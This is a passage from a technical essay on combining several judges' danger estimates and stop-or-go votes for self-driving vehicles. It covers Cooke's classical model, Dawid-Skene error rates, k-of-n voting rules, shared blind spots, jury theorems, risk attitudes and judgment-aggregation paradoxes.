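Setting $a = 1$ gives the logarithmic pool, and setting $a = n$ gives the multiplicative pool. The original estimates of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30 give these results at a base rate of 0.02.

| Strength of the correction, $a$ | Pooled probability | Action at a threshold of 0.10 |
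| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (all evidence shared) | 0.084 | Continue |
| 1.5 | 0.16 | Slow |
| 2 | 0.29 | Slow |
| 3 (all evidence separate) | 0.65 | Slow |

The direction of the correction is critical when danger is rare. Some methods push the average towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Squaring the pooled odds, for example, would cut the probability from 0.084 to 0.008, almost erasing the hazard. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes the adjustment more precisely as a move away from a prior probability, which raises the estimate here because the prior is lower.

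The base rate therefore also needs to be right. If pedestrians at this kerb actually step out 10% of the time, multiplicative pooling of the same three estimates gives only 0.058, because two of the judges gave estimates below that rate.

The strength of the correction is also uncertain. *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum post, reports that one team's best-fitting factor lay between 1.161 and 3.921. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, another post, notes that the data came from geopolitical questions and objects that the factor gives the analyst one more number to adjust. Nobody seems to have published a value for driving. Asking judges to write down what they noticed would at least show how much of their evidence overlaps.

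### Cooke's classical model

Equal weights give a careless judge as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by how well they answer seed questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't.

For each seed question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high number. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the low number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. These numbers create four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. If there are $N$ questions, $s_k$ is the share of true answers that fell in bin $k$, and $p_k$ is the share that should have,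 the analyst calculates

$$T = 2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln \frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

The calibration score $C$ is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates $C$ from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose two safety drivers each answer 20 seed questions. For the first driver, the four bins contain 2, 8, 8 and 2 true answers, so $T$ is 1.78 and $C$ is about 0.62. For the second driver, the bins contain 4, 6, 6 and 4. Eight true answers fell outside the range when only two should have, so $T$ is 12.4 and $C$ is about 0.006.

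Calibration alone would reward an expert who always gave enormous ranges, so the model also scores information:

$$I = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{questions}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the fraction of the question's fixed overall range that the expert's bin $k$ covers. Narrower ranges generally give a higher score. An expert's weight is proportional to $C \times I$, or zero if $C$ is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that maximises the combined expert's score and then pools the experts' distributions linearly.

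Calibration largely determines the weights because calibration scores vary much more between experts than information scores do. The first driver's calibration score is about 100 times the second's, and the gaps between real experts are often far wider. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that across 33 studies the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst's. According to *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), doubling an expert's information score roughly means halving the width of their 90% range.

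As a result, one person often gets nearly all the weight. If that happened with the three judges, the vehicle would continue if the judge who did best on the seed questions had estimated 0.02 or 0.08, and slow if that judge had estimated 0.30. The expert who scores best may still be a poor one. In a panel on political violence that Calleo reanalysed, all 15 scored experts had calibration scores below 0.001, and one of them received 98% of the weight.

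The analyst must also pool the experts' probabilities, not the ends of their ranges. If one expert expects a value between 0 and 1 and another between 10 and 11, averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert thought likely. Cooke and colleagues call averaging the ends a common and severe mistake.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Colson and Cooke found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of their 33 studies when both were scored on the same questions used to set the performance weights. That test favours performance weights, so the dispute is about how well they do on questions that were not used to set them.

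Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended this to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and performance weights did better in 42.

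This is a strong result, but it was scored on calibration multiplied by information, which performance weighting is designed to increase. On calibration alone, equal weights did better, averaging 0.54 on the held-out questions compared with 0.43 for performance weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.50, so neither figure is alarming. Performance weights scored higher on the combined measure because they produced narrower ranges. When the decision depends on a small chance of serious harm, narrower ranges may not be worth some loss of calibration.

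Much of the benefit may come simply from asking experts for ranges. Cooke and colleagues found that a plain average of the experts' middle estimates typically had errors 1.46 times those from pooling their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times those from pooling them with performance weights. Switching from equal to performance weights therefore cut the typical error by only about another 12%.

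The same researchers tested whether differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were luck, the panel's real average calibration should be higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions in about 2.5 of the 49 studies. It was in 20. This is good evidence that some experts are better than others. It doesn't establish Cooke and colleagues' conclusion that equal weighting is inferior, because a short test could still rank experts so unreliably that equal weights would do better.

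*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports an objection from Bolger and Rowe to weighting experts by their answers to seed questions. They argued that ten seed questions are too few, and that detecting a calibration difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements. The weights can also be very unstable. In Cooke and colleagues' data from a study of ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one split of the seed questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the split.

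Calleo adds that the answers to seed questions often share a cause. A surprising year for terrorism would affect the answers for several regions at once, and even a well-calibrated expert would get them wrong together. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should wrongly reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. The simulated pools were not much worse, though, because most of the experts who lost weight really were badly calibrated.

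Performance weights probably help most when the panel includes some very poor judges. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested them on panels of language models. Equally weighted averages were competitive when every model was strong but became fragile when unreliable models were added. For a small panel of trained safety drivers, equal weights seem a sensible default until there are enough varied seed questions to justify unequal ones.

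### Estimating error rates without known answers

Developers often have thousands of labelled clips but no independent record of which were dangerous. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model for this situation assumes that each clip has a hidden true label and that each rater has fixed error rates. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes these rates as a confusion matrix for each rater, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true label.

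The calculation starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority label for each clip. It uses this guess to estimate each rater's error rates, then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. If $\rho$ is the share of clips that are dangerous and $l_j$ is rater $j$'s label, the odds that a clip is dangerous are

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \prod_j \frac{P(l_j \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(l_j \mid \text{safe})}$$

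Suppose 10% of clips are dangerous. Ann flags 90% of the dangerous clips and 5% of the safe ones, Ben flags 60% and 5%, and Cara flags 60% and 20%. If only Ann flags a clip, the odds that it is dangerous are 0.111 × (0.90/0.05) × (0.40/0.95) × (0.40/0.80), or about 0.42, which is a probability of 0.30. A majority vote would classify the clip as safe, but its probability of danger is three times the threshold of 0.10.

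The multiplication is valid only if the raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose four of five raters always miss pedestrians behind parked vans, and the fifth always spots them. The labels fit the model best if the four are right and the fifth raises false alarms, so the model gives the best rater less influence on other clips too. Adding raters with the same blind spot raises the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. If every rater misses a hazard, the labels contain no trace of it. This happened when all three of Betschinske and Peters' labellers missed one overlap between recorded boxes. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) describes a similar weakness in software that looks for labelling errors, which can miss mistakes it shares with the human raters.

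Including some clips with known outcomes helps reveal blind spots that the judges share. The model still counts every departure from the true label as an error, though, so a judge with an unusually low threshold for calling a clip unsafe will appear to raise false alarms.

### Seed questions for safety drivers

There seems to be no published set of seed questions for safety drivers, but analysts could write many from recorded driving. They could pause a clip and ask how close a cyclist will come to a parked van, or how many seconds will pass before the lorry ahead moves off. They could also ask how many of the next 200 pedestrians filmed at a crossing will step out in front of a vehicle. Drivers would give low, middle and high answers, which the analysts would check against the rest of the recording.

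Cooke and colleagues suggest starting with the experiment that would answer the question directly, even if no one can run it. For the half-hidden pedestrian, that would mean replaying the same scene 1,000 times and counting how often she steps out. The closest substitute is probably to count how often pedestrians step out in similar recorded scenes.

The clips should come from many places and days. Drivers might misjudge thirty clips from one junction on one wet afternoon all for the same reason. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seed questions has a residual correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can provide more information than about 15 independent ones. Clips that ended in a takeover have no known answer, and leaving them out removes many of the scenes that worried drivers most.

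Checking calibration on ordinary events is feasible. If a driver gives a probability of 0.08 that the pedestrian will step out in each of 100 clips, about eight pedestrians should do so, and a count of 20 would show that she underestimates the risk. Calibration is much harder to check for injuries. Suppose one driver gives each of 1,000 clips a 0.001 chance of ending in injury, and another gives each a 0.003 chance. If one injury occurs, that result is only about 2.5 times as likely under the first driver's estimate as under the second's, which is weak evidence after 1,000 clips. A driver who always gives a probability of zero will usually appear well calibrated until an injury occurs.

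A better approach is to ask drivers only about the part of the risk that they can observe often:

$$P(\text{injury}) = P(\text{steps out}) \times P(\text{hit} \mid \text{steps out}) \times P(\text{injury} \mid \text{hit})$$

Drivers can estimate the first term, and recordings can show how accurate their estimates are. Engineers can estimate the second from the vehicle's speed and braking distance, and the third from injury records. This still assumes that drivers who are well calibrated on ordinary pedestrians are also well calibrated on unusual ones, such as a child who runs out from a queue of cars. Seed questions will contain few of these unusual cases.

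## Combining stop-or-go votes

In traffic, people rarely have time to state a probability. A safety driver brakes or doesn't, and a remote operator presses one button or another, so the system often receives only a vote to stop or go ("stop" here includes slowing down). A vote doesn't show how sure the judge was, but a record of how often each judge's votes are wrong is enough to compare the rules for combining votes.

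### Any one, most or all

Treat each judge as a detector with two error rates. The missed-hazard rate $m$ is the share of dangerous scenes in which the judge votes "go", and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of safe scenes in which the judge votes "stop". A k-of-n rule stops the vehicle if at least $k$ of the $n$ judges vote "stop". If all the judges have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently, the group's error rates are

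$$P(\text{missed hazard}) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j} (1-m)^j \, m^{n-j} \qquad P(\text{false alarm}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} f^j (1-f)^{n-j}$$

Suppose three judges err independently, and each has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. If any one of them can stop the vehicle, the group misses a hazard only when all three do, with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. Its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, because all three must correctly vote "go" to avoid a false alarm. If stopping requires a majority, the group misses a hazard when at least two judges do, with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1³ = 0.028, and its false-alarm rate is the same. If stopping requires all three votes, the miss rate is 0.271 and the false-alarm rate is 0.001.

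The table also shows what these rates mean for 10,000 scenes, of which 100 are dangerous.

| Rule | Missed-hazard rate | False-alarm rate | Missed hazards | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judge alone | 0.100 | 0.100 | 10 | 990 |
| Any one can stop | 0.001 | 0.271 | 0.1 | 2,683 |
| Majority | 0.028 | 0.028 | 2.8 | 277 |
| Unanimity | 0.271 | 0.001 | 27.1 | 10 |

A majority vote misses fewer hazards and raises fewer false alarms than a single judge. Switching from a majority to "any one can stop" prevents 2.7 missed hazards but adds about 2,406 false alarms, or 891 for each additional hazard caught. The switch is worthwhile only if a missed hazard is more than 891 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is less than 11 times as bad, requiring a unanimous vote to stop is the best of the three rules. If only one scene in 1,000 is dangerous, the threshold of 891 rises to about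 9,000.

A ratio of 891 is plausible if a missed hazard could kill somebody and a false alarm causes a two-second delay, but much less plausible if every false alarm causes an emergency stop on a motorway.

Safety engineers make the same choice when they install redundant channels, which are duplicate sets of sensors and circuits that can each signal for a shutdown. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can shut the plant down. With the same error rates of 0.1, the probability of missing a hazard is 0.01 and the probability of a false alarm is 0.19. Two-out-of-three is the majority rule, and it suits plants where failed and unnecessary shutdowns are both expensive. But hardware channels usually have error rates far below 0.1, and self-tests can detect many of their faults, whereas a judge who has overlooked a pedestrian is unaware of the mistake.

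Judges can also change their behaviour when the rule changes. A judge who knows that one vote is enough may leave borderline calls to someone else, which would raise $m$ and undo part of the benefit.

### When every judge misses the same hazard

The figure of 0.001 depends on the judges making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that in 5% of dangerous scenes an occlusion, such as a parked van, hides the hazard from all three. Each judge still misses 10% of hazards overall, so in the remaining scenes each must miss them at a lower rate, $q$:

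$$0.05 + 0.95\,q = 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.053$$

All three judges then miss a hazard with probability $0.05 + 0.95\,q^3$, or about 0.0501. The "any one can stop" rule now misses about 5% of hazards instead of 0.1%, although each judge is as good as before. Adding more judges with the same view cannot bring this below 5%.

| Rule | Missed hazards, independent mistakes | Missed hazards, shared occlusion |
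| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one can stop | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Unanimity | 27.1% | 19.2% |

The shared occlusion removes most of the reason for choosing "any one can stop" over a majority. If false alarms remain independent, switching from a majority to "any one can stop" still adds about 2,406 false alarms per 10,000 scenes but prevents only 0.75 missed hazards. A missed hazard would have to be about 3,200 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the switch.

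A judge with a different view helps much more than another judge with the same view. Suppose we replace one of the three judges with somebody who watches from the far side of the van and whose mistakes are independent of the others'. Even if this person misses 30% of hazards, the three judges together miss only about 1.6% under the "any one can stop" rule.

Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. The simple beta-factor model assumes that a fixed share of each channel's failures affects all the channels at once. In the example that share is half, much higher than engineers would normally assume for well-separated hardware. Nobody seems to have published a value for safety drivers. The overlap that all three of Betschinske and Peters' labellers missed is only weak evidence of a shared blind spot, because independent mistakes could produce the same result up to one time in four.

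*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) analyses a general version of the problem. Suppose you know that a defendant is guilty and that ten jurors have voted "not guilty". You would expect the eleventh to get it wrong too, because the evidence they all saw must be misleading. Dietrich and List prove that adding jurors removes errors in interpreting the evidence but can't correct for misleading evidence. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

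Dietrich and List show that even a unanimous verdict from an arbitrarily large jury may not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same limit applies to judges who all watch the same video. Suppose an ideal observer would draw the right conclusion from the video in 95% of dangerous scenes and 95% of safe ones. A unanimous vote can then multiply or divide the odds of danger by at most 0.95/0.05 = 19, even if a thousand people watch. If the probability of danger starts at 0.30, a unanimous "go" reduces it to about 0.022. That is still above an action threshold of 0.01, so no number of "go" votes from people watching that video would justify driving on.

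### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the theorem assumes that judges are right or wrong independently of one another and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of judges and approaches 1. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three judges, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101.

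Driving panels are unlikely to meet these assumptions. Secret voting stops judges from influencing each other, but it doesn't make their mistakes independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other things that can lead people to make the same mistakes, including shared evidence, concepts and methods, and distractions such as noise or heat. Safety drivers who took the same course and are looking through the same wet windscreen share all of these.

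Being right more than half the time is also too weak a requirement when danger is rare, because judges who always vote "go" would meet it and miss every hazard. A later version of the theorem requires each judge to be right more than half the time in dangerous scenes and in safe scenes separately. Voting makes performance worse where judges fall short of this. If each judge recognises only 40% of a certain kind of hazard, a panel of three voting by majority recognises 35%, and a panel of 11 about 25%.

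The independence and competence requirements are difficult to satisfy together. To remove the effect of a common cause, an analyst has to compare scenes that share it, such as those where a van blocks the view. The judges' remaining mistakes might then be independent, but most judges may be wrong most of the time in those scenes. The encyclopedia describes a more realistic theorem, which assumes that the judges are equally good and are competent in more kinds of situation than they are incompetent in. Larger groups still do better under this theorem, but the accuracy of even a very large group is limited by how often it faces situations in which its members are competent.

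The theorem also applies only if a fact makes one vote right and the other wrong. Whether the pedestrian will step out is such a fact, but whether the vehicle should slow also depends on the judge's threshold for slowing. The encyclopedia describes a similar ambiguity in presidential elections, where some voters may choose the candidate who best serves the public good while others choose the one who best satisfies citizens' preferences. A ballot for safety judges should therefore specify the threshold or include only the factual question.

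### Giving better judges more weight

Adding weaker judges can make a majority worse. Suppose three judges have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, each the same in dangerous and safe scenes, and make their mistakes independently. Their majority is right with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.792$$

The best judge alone would be right 90% of the time.

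Bayes' rule gives the weights that avoid this loss. A "stop" vote from a judge with accuracy $a_i$ multiplies the odds of danger by $a_i/(1-a_i)$, and a "go" vote divides the odds by the same number. Let $v_i$ be +1 for "stop" and −1 for "go", and let $\rho$ be the share of scenes that are dangerous. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

$$\ln(\text{odds of danger}) = \ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} + \sum_i v_i w_i \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}$$

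The vehicle should stop when these odds exceed the odds at the action threshold, $p^*/(1-p^*)$. If $\rho$ and $p^*$ are equal, their terms cancel and the vehicle stops whenever the weighted sum of the votes is positive.

The judge with accuracy 0.9 has a weight of ln 9 = 2.20, and the other two have weights of ln 1.5 = 0.41 each. The weaker judges' combined weight is 0.81, which is less than 2.20, so the best judge decides every case. Outvoting her would take six judges with an accuracy of 0.6, or two with an accuracy above 0.75.

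She controls the decision only when $\rho$ and $p^*$ are fairly close. If danger occurs in 1% of scenes and the threshold is 0.10, the weighted sum has to exceed ln 11 = 2.40. Her vote with one other gives only 2.20, so the vehicle stops only if all three judges vote "stop". If instead a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the sum has to exceed only −2.31, and any one judge can stop the vehicle. The same weights can therefore produce unanimity, rule by one judge or "any one can stop", depending on how common danger is and how much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm.

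If a judge's miss rate $m$ differs from their false-alarm rate $f$, a "stop" vote adds $\ln((1-m)/f)$ to the sum and a "go" vote adds $\ln(m/(1-f))$. The Dawid and Skene model uses the same calculation.

Accuracy is also hard to measure. A judge who gets 18 of 20 test clips right has an estimated accuracy of 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.99. At 0.68 her weight would be 0.75 and the two weaker judges could outvote her, so twenty clips are too few to justify letting her decide alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument for large electorates, that nobody can establish people's competence well enough to justify excluding those who seem less competent.

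### The votes on the half-hidden pedestrian

At a threshold of 0.10, the first two judges vote "go" and the third votes "stop", so the vehicle slows under "any one can stop" and continues under the other two rules.

When all the judges use the same threshold, a k-of-n vote is equivalent to comparing the $k$-th highest estimate with that threshold. "Any one can stop" uses the highest estimate (0.30), a majority uses the median (0.08), and unanimity uses the lowest (0.02). The vehicle therefore starts to slow at cost ratios of about 2.3, 11.5 and 49 to 1 respectively.

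A vote also discards how far each estimate is from the threshold. If the third judge had been 95% sure that the pedestrian would step out, the majority vote would still have been to go. Weighting the votes by accuracy recovers only part of this information. Suppose pedestrians at this kerb step out 2% of the time, the third judge has an accuracy of 0.9 and the others have 0.6. Their votes multiply the odds that the pedestrian will step out by 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, which gives a probability of about 0.075, and the vehicle continues. If all three had an accuracy of 0.9, the probability would be only 0.002. Pooling the original estimates gave a probability between 0.084 and 0.65, depending on how much evidence the judges shared. When there is time to collect estimates, as there is for recorded clips, votes are a poor substitute.

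### What too many stops cost

If anyone can stop the vehicle, only about one stop in 28 would be for a real hazard in the example with 10,000 scenes. The other 27 can also cause harm, so this rule may be less safe than it seems.

A false alarm can cause a rear-end collision if the driver behind does not brake in time. Suppose one missed hazard in ten injures somebody. "Any one can stop" adds 891 false alarms for each extra hazard it catches, so it would cause more injuries than it prevents if more than one false alarm in about 8,900 injured somebody. The injury rate is probably well below that for a gentle slowdown on a quiet street, but it may not be for hard braking in dense, fast traffic. The comparison also counts all injuries equally, although a pedestrian hit at speed will often be hurt more badly than someone in a car hit from behind.

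Stopped vehicles also block the road, including for ambulances. One car waiting a minute for a remote operator does little harm, but false alarms can share a cause, just as missed hazards can. Fog or a failed traffic light could stop hundreds of cars at once, and each would then cause a far worse delay than if it had stopped alone. A penalty for false alarms based on one stopped car would therefore be too low.

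If the votes trigger a warning instead of the brakes, somebody still has to act on it. The "any one can stop" rule detects 99.9% of hazards and a majority rule detects 97.2%, but 27 out of 28 warnings under the first rule are false. If those false warnings led a driver to ignore even slightly more than about one real warning in 37, the first rule would miss more hazards than a majority rule whose warnings the driver always obeyed.

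Developers can reduce all three problems by matching the response to the number of "stop" votes. For example, one vote could make the vehicle ease off the accelerator, and two could make it brake. Slowing slightly when there is no need does less harm than stopping unnecessarily, so it can require fewer votes.

### One trip or the whole fleet

Two judges can agree on the probability and on how bad each outcome would be, and still vote differently because their attitudes to risk differ. The threshold of 0.10 assumes that people are risk neutral, meaning they care about the average outcome but not about how widely outcomes vary. Many people are risk averse, so they accept a worse average in return for a smaller chance of something terrible.

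The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory treats this as rational. For a gamble with two outcomes, it starts from the worse one and adds the possible improvement multiplied by $r(P)$, where $P$ is the probability of the better outcome. A risk-neutral person has $r(P) = P$, and a risk-averse one might have $r(P) = P^2$. If a missed hazard costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1, this risk-averse person should slow when

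$$-1 + p^2 > -9 + 9(1-p)^2$$

This is true for any $p$ above about 0.057. The judge who estimated 0.08 would then vote to slow, and the majority would switch to slowing, even though no judge had changed their mind about the pedestrian or the costs.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) argues that whether a vehicle should be risk averse depends on whom it acts for. She calls this the moral proxy problem. A car could stand in for the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, such as its user, or for the designers and regulators who determine how thousands of cars behave.

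In Thoma's main driving example, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in a car coming up from behind. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.002 against 0.003. Thoma thinks many people would still stay in lane to rule out killing two people, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

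A designer has to decide all such cases at once. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people. Changing lanes would kill about 200, with a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. Staying in lane, which seemed a reasonable precaution on one trip, would therefore cause about 100 extra deaths. Thoma concludes that a car acting for designers or regulators should be risk neutral in each case, while one acting for an individual should sometimes be risk averse.

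Her argument is strong if the cases are independent, but a fleet's mistakes often won't be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every car has the same sensor fault, which makes changing lanes three times as dangerous as the software calculates. Changing lanes would kill about 600 people if the cars have the fault and 200 if they don't. The average, 240, is still below the 300 deaths expected from staying in lane, but there is now about a 10% chance that changing lanes kills more people than staying would, and more trips won't reduce that chance. A regulator could reasonably be risk averse about that.

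The number of cases and the size of the advantage also matter. Thoma gives another example in which a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Over 100 choices, the gamble saves 150 people on average and almost never fewer than the 100 that the certain option would save. In her longer treatment, she also considers a 34% chance of saving three. The gamble is still better on average, but over 100 choices it would save fewer than 100 people about 46% of the time. It would take more than 30,000 choices to bring the chance of doing worse than the certain option below 0.5%.

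Thoma gives arguments for both sides without choosing between them, and thinks the answer may depend on the application. On one side, if the law holds users responsible for what their cars do, it seems unfair to make the cars take risks that those users would reject. Letting people choose their own risk settings also respects reasonable disagreement. On the other side, designers choose for the whole fleet, and to design as if each trip were the only one, they would have to disregard predictable deaths. Luck also partly determines which cars meet a dangerous situation, which is a reason to hold a company or all its users responsible instead of the unlucky few.

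One could reply that individuals would agree to a common setting anyway. Gogoll and Müller argue that if people could choose their own settings, each might pick a selfish one even though all would prefer that everyone had an altruistic one. Thoma accepts this where one car's behaviour affects the outcomes for others. But in the lane example the cases are independent, so a risk-averse user gains nothing on their own trip by accepting the designer's rule.

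Another problem, raised in a reader's comment on Thoma's shorter article, is that the individual perspective doesn't determine what the designer should build if a reasonable individual could choose either accident. User settings would solve this, as would a rule that Thoma finds attractive. Under that rule, anyone choosing for a person whose attitude to risk is unknown adopts the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable.

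*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) asks whether someone choosing for another person may use any reasonable attitude to risk, must use a particular one, or must defer to that person's own. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) argue that deference makes most sense for software that represents its user, such as an assistant that writes their emails. They are less sure about software that is only a tool. They also limit deference, since matching the preferences of someone who likes to drive 30 mph over the speed limit would be unacceptable.

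A more basic problem with deferring to the user is that in traffic, the user is often not the person at risk. In Thoma's lane example, the car's own passenger is safe either way, but deferring to the passenger would let their attitude to risk decide how much danger a stranger at the roadside and two strangers in another car should face. For the same reason, a threshold for protecting pedestrians shouldn't depend on who is in the car. A public body should set it for the whole fleet, with extra caution in case the fleet's mistakes share a cause. Passengers could still choose how gently the car accelerates.

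Looking at the whole fleet also makes it easier to see when missed hazards are given the wrong weight relative to false alarms. Take 10,000 scenes in which the pedestrian has an 8% chance of stepping out. A fleet that always continued would have 800 people step out in front of vehicles that had not slowed, and one that always slowed would do so unnecessarily 9,200 times. If a missed hazard counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm, continuing is the better policy. Anyone who is risk neutral across the fleet and finds that unacceptable must think a missed hazard is more than 11.5 times as bad.

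## Combining linked judgements and rankings of manoeuvres

In a stop-or-go vote, each judge answers one question. Developers may also want to record the judges' reasons so that somebody can explain the vehicle's action afterwards. But if judges vote on the reasons as well as the action, the majority's answers can contradict each other. Majority preferences can also contradict each other when judges rank three or more manoeuvres.

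### A majority for each reason but not for slowing

Suppose the vehicle should slow if the half-hidden pedestrian is about to step out and the vehicle could not then stop in time. Otherwise, it should continue. Three judges assess each condition and apply this rule correctly.

| | About to step out? | Unable to stop in time? | Slow? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
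| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each reason for slowing, but a majority also rejects slowing. None of the judges has made a logical mistake.

This is the doctrinal paradox, which the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described in courts where several judges sit together. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, shows that it can also arise outside courts, whenever people vote on three or more statements that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection of them could be.

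The conflict can arise even when everyone agrees on the conclusion. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes employees voting on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. Every employee opposes the sacrifice, but a majority accepts each of the three premises that would together justify it. For the vehicle, a third premise could be that nobody is following closely behind. If each of the three judges rejected a different premise, all of them would oppose slowing, but two of the three would still accept each premise.

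### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

A different voting rule might seem to be the answer. List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet all of these conditions, even if the judges vote only on two separate claims and on whether both are true:

- The rule works for every combination of answers, as long as each judge's own answers are complete and consistent (universal domain).
- Every judge counts equally, so it makes no difference who gave which answers (anonymity).
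- The group's answer on each statement depends only on the judges' answers to that statement, and in the same way for every statement (systematicity).
- The group's answers are complete and consistent, and include everything that follows logically from them.

The table above is enough to prove this for three judges. Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of judges who accept a statement can matter. Two judges accept "she is about to step out", two accept "the vehicle could not stop in time", and two accept "do not slow". If two votes are enough, the group accepts all three statements, which contradict each other. If two votes are not enough, the group rejects "do not slow" and must therefore accept "slow", but it has also rejected both premises that slowing requires. List and Pettit's proof covers groups of two or more judges.

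### Voting on the reasons or on the action

A designer therefore has to give up at least one condition. Most practical methods give up systematicity by treating some questions differently from others. The choice of condition affects what the vehicle does and how people can explain it later.

| Method | Action | Explanation afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote on the premises only | Slow | Most judges thought she was about to step out, and most thought the vehicle could not stop in time |
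| Vote on the action only | Continue | Most judges opposed slowing, but for conflicting reasons |
| Decide in order: step out, slow, stop in time | Continue | She was about to step out, but the vehicle could have stopped (most judges disagreed) |
| Decide in order: stop in time, slow, step out | Continue | The vehicle could not have stopped, but she was not about to step out (most judges disagreed) |

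A vote on the action is the hardest to explain. If the vehicle hits the pedestrian and an investigator asks why it continued, B would say that it could have stopped, and C would say that the pedestrian wasn't going to step out. Two of the three judges rejected each reason. A vote on the premises gives a coherent explanation, although most of the judges opposed the action it leads to.

Voting on the premises also seems to be more accurate than voting on the conclusion. *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments* summarises earlier comparisons in which premise voting usually did better. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) found that it tracked the truth better than any other procedure that met their requirements, though they warn that it isn't always easy to implement.

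The improvement can bring more false alarms. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 80% of the time and all mistakes are independent. When both premises are true, three judges fail to slow the vehicle about 20% of the time by voting on the premises and 30% by voting on the action. When only one premise is true, they slow it unnecessarily about 9% of the time by voting on the premises and 7% by voting on the action. With an "and" rule like this one, voting on the premises slows the vehicle whenever voting on the action would, and sometimes when it would not.

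The opposite happens with an "or" rule. Suppose the vehicle should slow if the pedestrian is about to step out or a cyclist is about to swerve. A expects only the pedestrian to step out, B expects only the cyclist to swerve, and C expects neither. Two judges want to slow, but each hazard gets only one vote, so a premise vote makes the vehicle continue. Many road scenes have several possible hazards, and different judges may notice different ones, so a developer should not require a separate majority for each hazard.

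Asking people which procedure they prefer may not settle which one to use. In two experiments, Bonnefon found that presenting the same set of judgements positively or negatively could reverse people's preferred procedure, which led to large swings in the final decision.

### Choosing an order of questions

A more general method is for the group to take the questions in a fixed order and decide each by majority vote, unless the earlier answers settle it. If the group decides first that the pedestrian is about to step out and then that the vehicle should not slow, it must conclude that the vehicle could have stopped in time. Two judges rejected that claim, and it might be physically false.

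List points out that whoever chooses the order can manipulate the result. The developer should therefore fix the order before anyone votes and justify it in the safety case. A sensible order would start with measurable facts. For example, a vehicle travelling at 20 mph that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop. If the vehicle can calculate this reliably, the judges don't need to vote on whether it could stop, and the paradox disappears.

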